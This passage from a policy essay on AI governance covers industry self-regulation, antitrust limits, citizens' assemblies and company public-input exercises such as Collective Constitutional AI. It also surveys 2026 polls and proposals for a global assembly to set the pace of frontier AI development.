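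Critics fear a subtler version of this in AI. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the labs' views on safety are sincere, but he also thinks that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have weak defences against cheaper rivals. Mozilla estimated in September that models with published weights were just over four months behind the best closed ones. Rules that made weights hard to publish could improve safety and also greatly benefit OpenAI by limiting this competition.

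Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". He has a commercial interest too, but he is right that it matters who writes the rules. The Authority would decide which models count as frontier models, and people in the industry worry that it would shut out open-source developers.

One reply is that an industry has its own reasons to police itself. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* cites the American nuclear industry after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Public support for nuclear power had collapsed because of one plant, and the other operators realised that their own future depended on their worst competitor. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares them with their peers.

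The institute is widely credited with making reactors safer, but it always worked alongside a government regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator ordered the plant to shut in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute keeps its plant ratings confidential. Peer pressure can therefore improve safety without giving people who live near a plant any say or even much information.

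Nguyen and colleagues would change the funding rather than rely on the make-up of the board. Under their proposal, AI companies could not fund the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry money would go to shared testing equipment, and research institutions and civil rights groups with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. Developers would have to commit both funding and access for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This is better than adding a few independent experts to a board, though someone still has to find neutral funding.

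California may stop letting companies set their own minimum AI safety standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that recommendations released on 18 November would have the state set them and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. An industry body could then work out the technical details without deciding how much safety was enough. These are still only recommendations, and public supervisors can fail too. For example, the SEC received detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff, a former board member of FINRA's predecessor, for years before his fraud collapsed in 2008.

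### Antitrust law

The Authority's founders compete with one another, and American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their best models for three months, a court might see that as an agreement to restrict supply.

Good intentions may not protect an industry body from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The steel companies also lost in 1988, when the Court refused to treat their campaign against plastic conduit as protected lobbying.

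Courts usually allow competitors to write technical standards if the process is fair and the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. A 2004 law also limits the damages standards bodies face if they meet conditions including openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. Agreeing on how to test a model is therefore much safer legally than agreeing on when to release it. Giving hospitals and small developers seats on a standards body would strengthen its claim to balance.

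Government supervision can offer firmer protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the fixed commissions charged by stock exchange members, because Congress had given the SEC power over those commissions. An Authority without a government supervisor would not have this defence, so the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis mentions would probably need help from Congress.

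### People without an organisation

Elected sector seats favour people who already have an organisation. More than half of the world's workers are in informal jobs, such as street vending or unregistered farm labour, and few of them belong to the unions that choose ILO delegates. Patients and volunteer software maintainers also often lack an organisation to represent them, whereas a bank's trade association could nominate a delegate immediately.

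People sometimes organise when they have a chance to influence a decision. Cleaners and nannies from many countries built an international network when the International Labour Organization (ILO) began work on a treaty for domestic workers, and some of them joined their national unions' delegations to the conference. The ILO adopted the treaty in 2011 after two years of negotiations, but the organising had started before the negotiations did. To give people time to organise, a seat on an AI body would have to exist well before the model that made it important.

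Nguyen and colleagues suggest reserving seats for public interest organisations and allied governments from the start. This is quicker, but someone has to choose the organisations. If the Authority's founders do it, they will probably choose groups they already know.

Software maintainers might find it easier to choose a delegate. Several large open-source projects belong to foundations, such as the Apache Software Foundation and the Python Software Foundation, whose members elect their boards. Those foundations could jointly choose a delegate within weeks. Many small but important programs belong to no foundation, and their maintainers would need a public register to sign up to vote.

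## Citizens' assemblies and public input exercises

In a citizens' assembly, a group drawn by lot to resemble a population studies a question and makes recommendations. Selection by lot can include people who belong to no union, foundation or trade association. A street vendor has roughly the same chance of an invitation as the head of a bankers' lobby, and neither needs to have followed AI policy beforehand.

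### How an assembly works

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which met from October 2019 to June 2020, is a good example of the procedure. The government first set the question of how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 while being fair to poorer people. A polling firm then called randomly generated telephone numbers, and the organisers chose 150 participants from the people who were willing to come.

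Most people ignore invitations to citizens' assemblies, and those who accept tend to be more interested in the subject. Before Britain's 2020 climate assembly, organisers wrote to 30,000 addresses and 1,748 people volunteered, or about 6%. To correct for some of this, a computer draws a final group from the volunteers that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region. This gives volunteers from groups that seldom volunteer a better chance of being picked. The British organisers also matched the group to a national poll on how much people worried about climate change, because worried people would otherwise probably have dominated the group. Organisers can only correct for traits they think to measure, though.

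The members then hear evidence from scientists, officials and campaigners, and question them. They discuss the evidence in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps talkative members from dominating. The French members met over seven long weekends, received a juror's daily allowance and had lawyers to help turn their ideas into legal text. They voted on their proposals in batches and sent 149 to the government. Finally, the authority officially replies, explaining what it will do with each recommendation.

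### Likeness without authorisation

The lottery makes an assembly resemble the population, which is one of the relations Pitkin distinguished, but the population has not authorised it. People outside the assembly didn't choose its members, can't dismiss them and may not know their names. Claudia Chwalisz, who runs DemNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, sees an advantage in this. She points out in Denizen's *Citizens Assemblies* that members can't be re-elected, so they have no campaign to finance and no donors to please. But members also have nothing to lose if they ignore the rest of the public.

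The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that assembly members resemble the public when they arrive, but are meant to learn things and change their minds. By the end they may no longer think like the people who stayed at home, who have no particular reason to defer to them. Defenders reply that everybody had a chance of a seat, and that an assembly shows what the public would think if it had time to study the question. This is a good reason to listen to an assembly, but any right to decide has to come from somewhere else, such as a law that gives the assembly its task or a referendum on its proposals.

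An assembly that resembles the whole population can also miss the people with the strongest claim to be heard. If 30,000 Americans look after computers at small hospitals, about one in ninety assemblies of 100 adults drawn at random from the whole country would include one of them. The hospitals would have to appear as witnesses, so an assembly can't replace a delegate they elect.

### What governments did with the recommendations

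Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 consisted of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The government promised to answer each report in parliament within four months and, if it accepted a constitutional change, to say when it would hold a referendum. It often missed the deadline. Still, by the end of 2018 Irish voters had decided three of the convention's proposals. They approved same-sex marriage with 62% of the vote and removed blasphemy from the constitution, but overwhelmingly rejected a lower minimum age for presidents.

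The Citizens' Assembly that followed had 99 citizens, a judge as chair and no politicians. In 2017, 64% of its voting members supported access to abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee reviewed the assembly's report, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The two percentages are close, but the assembly and the electorate answered different questions.

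A later Irish assembly, on gender equality, had less success. It wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government's amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, and 74% of voters rejected it in March 2024. The result is little evidence of how voters would have judged the assembly's own wording, which was not on the ballot.

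France is the more discouraging case. President Macron had promised to send the climate convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament, the voters or the regulators. In June 2020 he accepted all but three of the 149, but ministers and parliament then changed many of the rest. For example, the convention's members wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. Reporterre, an environmental news site, calculated in March 2021 that the government had adopted 10% of the proposals unchanged, weakened or altered 37% and rejected 53%. Ministers, who also counted measures they had partly adopted, claimed a much better record. The members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

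Macron's promise was bolder than the Irish one, but vaguer. The Irish government had to reply by a set date, and any change to the constitution had to go to a referendum anyway. An AI developer could similarly promise to answer each recommendation, with reasons, before it releases its next model. The referendum would be harder to copy, because nobody outside the company has the final vote.

### What AI companies have asked the public

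The best-known experiment is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written account of how they should behave. The researchers asked roughly 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants used a website called Polis to suggest rules and vote on one another's suggestions, but they couldn't reply to each other. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

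The software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept statements that did well in every group, so that a large group couldn't outvote a small one. They turned these statements into principles, trained a model on them and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half, and the public one put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. According to Abiri, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

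Anthropic didn't sell that model, but in 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution behind Claude 3. In January 2026 it published a new 79-page constitution, which Abiri complains neither mentions the experiment nor incorporates its lessons. He also points out that the headline figure of 50% overlap means 50% divergence.

The second point is weaker than it sounds, because a principle can be missing from one list simply because nobody thought of it. A divergence of half doesn't mean the public disagreed with half of what Anthropic wrote. But Abiri is right that the company had shown public input to be practical and then left it out when writing a far more important document. A thousand people could have commented on a draft, but Anthropic would still have decided which comments to accept, and Abiri wants public institutions to hold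 that power.

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to develop ways to ask the public what rules AI systems should follow. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support. The programme produced prototypes and led OpenAI to set up a small "collective alignment" team. In 2025 this team asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts, then compared their choices with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others.

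Meta's Community Forums came closest to a citizens' assembly, because participants talked to one another. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying on Meta's virtual reality platform. Two further forums, in 2023 and 2024, each brought together more than 1,000 people to discuss how AI chatbots should treat their users, including what the chatbots should disclose and how long they should keep data. It is hard to trace any particular product change to these discussions. In 2025, reporters revealed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. Siu (2025), associate director of the Stanford laboratory that ran the forums with Meta, complained in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a small group still sets such rules in private.

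All three companies asked how a model should behave, but none asked whether or when to release one, or to whom. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder. It can improve how a chatbot behaves, but it gave a hospital worried about attackers no chance to comment on release. The companies could easily have asked about release. Ordinary people would find it no harder to discuss whether hospitals should get a hacking model before banks than how a chatbot should talk about politics.

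### What polls can and cannot establish

A poll is a much cheaper way to hear from a whole population. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026:

| Pollster and date | Wording | Sample and margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 points | 71% too quickly |
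| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should companies do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
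| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI "moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace"? | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | 59% too quickly |

In every poll, a majority chose the more cautious answers. In three of the four polls that published results by party, so did most Republicans. These results contradict any official's claim that only a few activists want to slow down.

Quinnipiac and CBS polled within about ten days of each other, but 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 55% of CBS's. The margins of error are far too small to explain the 22-point gap. Differences in how the pollsters reach people may explain part of it, but the main cause is probably the wording. Quinnipiac offered a pause until someone had evaluated the systems' safety, which is easier to agree to than slowing down with no stated purpose or end. Both results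 can be accurate, so politicians can cite either one.

Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that about three in four Californians surveyed by the Carnegie Endowment in the spring said the government should require testing of advanced models. Wiblin cites a figure that four in five people nationally favor keeping safety rules even if they slow development. But Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, finds little consensus on who should write the rules, though one survey found that Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry.

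Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, describes polls as only broad indicators of what people think of different proposals. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast has had a few seconds to think, has heard no evidence and hasn't had to give anything up. The answer doesn't show whether that person would still favour a delay if it left hospitals without a tool for finding flaws. If 77% want a slowdown, Congress has a reason to act, but the poll doesn't give any particular company or expert a mandate to run the slowdown. These polls also surveyed only Americans.

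### A global assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly as a solution to the race between companies and between states. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota argued in 2023 for picking citizens at random to govern AI.

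Landemore and Tang start from Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. Altman and Musk agreed with him, yet the race continued. Landemore and Tang think the players are in a stag hunt, a game in which several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters would rather have the stag, and one leaves only for fear that another is about to.

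Suppose, for illustration, that two companies each get a payoff of 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so it does better by slowing down if *p* is above two-thirds. The companies can therefore both choose to slow down without a world government forcing them, as long as each has good reason to trust that the other will too.

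Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need verification and a witness they all believe. Embedded evaluators could verify whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to be reassured by them, and a rival government has even less. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of the companies and the governments.

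The 2021 Global Assembly on climate offers a precedent for choosing such a group. Its organisers used population data to pick 100 places around the world, had local organisations find candidates there, and drew one member for each place. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) describe a permanent successor that was then starting with climate, and they hoped it would turn to AI. The EU's citizens' panels suggest that language differences are manageable. The EU has held ten panels with about 2,000 randomly selected citizens in all, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*.

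An assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about four American members and seventeen or eighteen Chinese members. Fairness to the world requires this balance, but the US government might refuse to listen to the assembly because of it. Members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to speak, which would give other governments a reason to doubt what they said.

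The bigger question is whether the race is a stag hunt. If racing alone brought 5 instead, a company would do better by racing whatever it expected its rival to do. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness can solve. President Trump seems to see the situation this way. Hendrix quotes him telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry responded to the call for a slowdown by warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition", according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Amodei himself would not slow American companies by more than their lead over China.

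Governments could make racing alone unprofitable by imposing a large enough fine on any company that broke the agreed pace. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this point about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei likens to bank supervisors. Banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties. An assembly would also need government penalties behind it, since it could expose a company that cheated but couldn't punish it. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) also calls for governments to cooperate, so the assembly is presumably meant to help them reach an agreement, not replace one.

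Even so, the proposal could work between companies sooner than between states. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, recruit the same people and say they would like to be more careful. A believable report that all three were keeping to a common limit might be enough for them, if antitrust law allowed the limit.

### Single releases or standing rules

A global assembly could hardly decide on an individual model release. Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement, whereas the French convention spent nearly nine months on one question in one language. Sharing the evidence with a hundred people would also be dangerous.

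Xiyue (2026) reaches a similar view in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. The paper argues that assemblies are well suited to questions about values, such as how much risk is acceptable, but badly suited to finding out what went wrong in a technical incident, which takes specialised knowledge and may mean revealing information that others could misuse. Xiyue adds that emergencies are difficult for assemblies because they call for a fast response within limits that the public has already accepted. An assembly could help to set those limits in advance.

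It could say, for instance, that no developer may release a model above a certain level of hacking ability until the makers of essential software have had two months to fix flaws in that software. Evaluators would measure the ability and a regulator would enforce the rule. Tang's own remarks suggest a narrow agenda. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), she compares AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. She says known and safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and only work in unknown territory needs to slow down.

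*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions from those submitted by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer could ignore all three, but it would then lose access to federal contracts that required one of them. This penalty might give standing rules some force, and the companies' own exercises had nothing like it. The council would still have no say over releases, and a model with an excellent constitution might be as useful to criminals as to legitimate users.

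One precedent for laypeople judging a particular dangerous technology before it went ahead comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice the genes of one species into another. The mayor feared a plague. The city appointed a review board that included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, and the riskier experiments were delayed while it held months of hearings. The board allowed the research with safeguards close to those that scientists had already recommended. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits these clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of the biotechnology industry. That may be partly true, but the presence of Harvard and MIT surely helped too.

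City officials picked the members, so the board had less claim to be representative of Cambridge than one chosen by lottery. But it shows that people without scientific training can master a difficult subject and reach a sensible decision. The laboratory could also wait for the board's decision, which developers cannot do in most AI releases.

Smaller groups could decide faster. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes standing juries, including one for safety review, that could reconvene at short notice. Their members would already know the basics. Secrecy need not rule them out, since jurors in American espionage trials can see classified evidence without a security clearance. If an assembly had already settled the principles, a jury of twelve could probably decide in a week whether small hospitals should get a model before everyone else. Staged releases would give a jury more time.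 For example, it could have spent the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 considering whether the public was ready for such a model.

### Cost, speed and framing

The French convention cost more than €5 million. That is very little for a company with tens of billions in revenue, so cost is a serious objection mainly to holding an assembly for every model. Who pays matters more, because an assembly that depended on a yearly grant from OpenAI would have trouble reporting neutrally on OpenAI's conduct. A fund that the donors couldn't withdraw, like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board, would help.

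In her August essay, Landemore addresses the problem of speed by proposing that AI companies first use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months. Online discussions between people from around the world would improve the draft, and national assemblies and a global one could later amend or replace it. Anthropic has shown that the first step is possible by having an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week.

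Landemore admits that a chatbot's users are not a representative sample of humanity. They also exclude most of the people threatened by a model capable of hacking. The models that summarise the answers may distort them too. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries it compared them with. The companies would also be collecting complaints about themselves. Using several competing models would make it harder for one company to slant the summary, but a few companies would still control all the models. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

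A safer use of AI is to help an assembly hear from people outside it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes how 50 randomly chosen Seoul residents deliberated on climate policy themselves, while software sorted submissions from other citizens and showed which views were widely shared.

An assembly's organisers can steer it through their choice of question, briefing material and witnesses. The French members were asked how to meet an emissions target but never whether it was the right one. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training material, so the council would learn about AI partly from the companies it was meant to direct. Organisers can reduce the problem by having opposing groups approve the briefing and by letting members call their own witnesses and add to the agenda. Ireland's convention chose two extra subjects. On one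 of them, 85% of its members voted to strengthen economic and social rights in the constitution, but the government never held a referendum on the proposal.

The timing of an assembly also frames its conclusions. A contributor to *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a forum discussion, imagines a world assembly on the environment in the early 1970s. It might have called air pollution urgent and climate change a problem for later, and officials could have cited this as the public's view for decades. An assembly on AI in 2019 would probably have worried about fake news written by GPT-2. Its conclusions would have needed an expiry date, and conclusions reached today would need one too. Frazier's plan would provide one through the council's two-year terms, and government testers could reconvene the council earlier if a new model made its choices obsolete.
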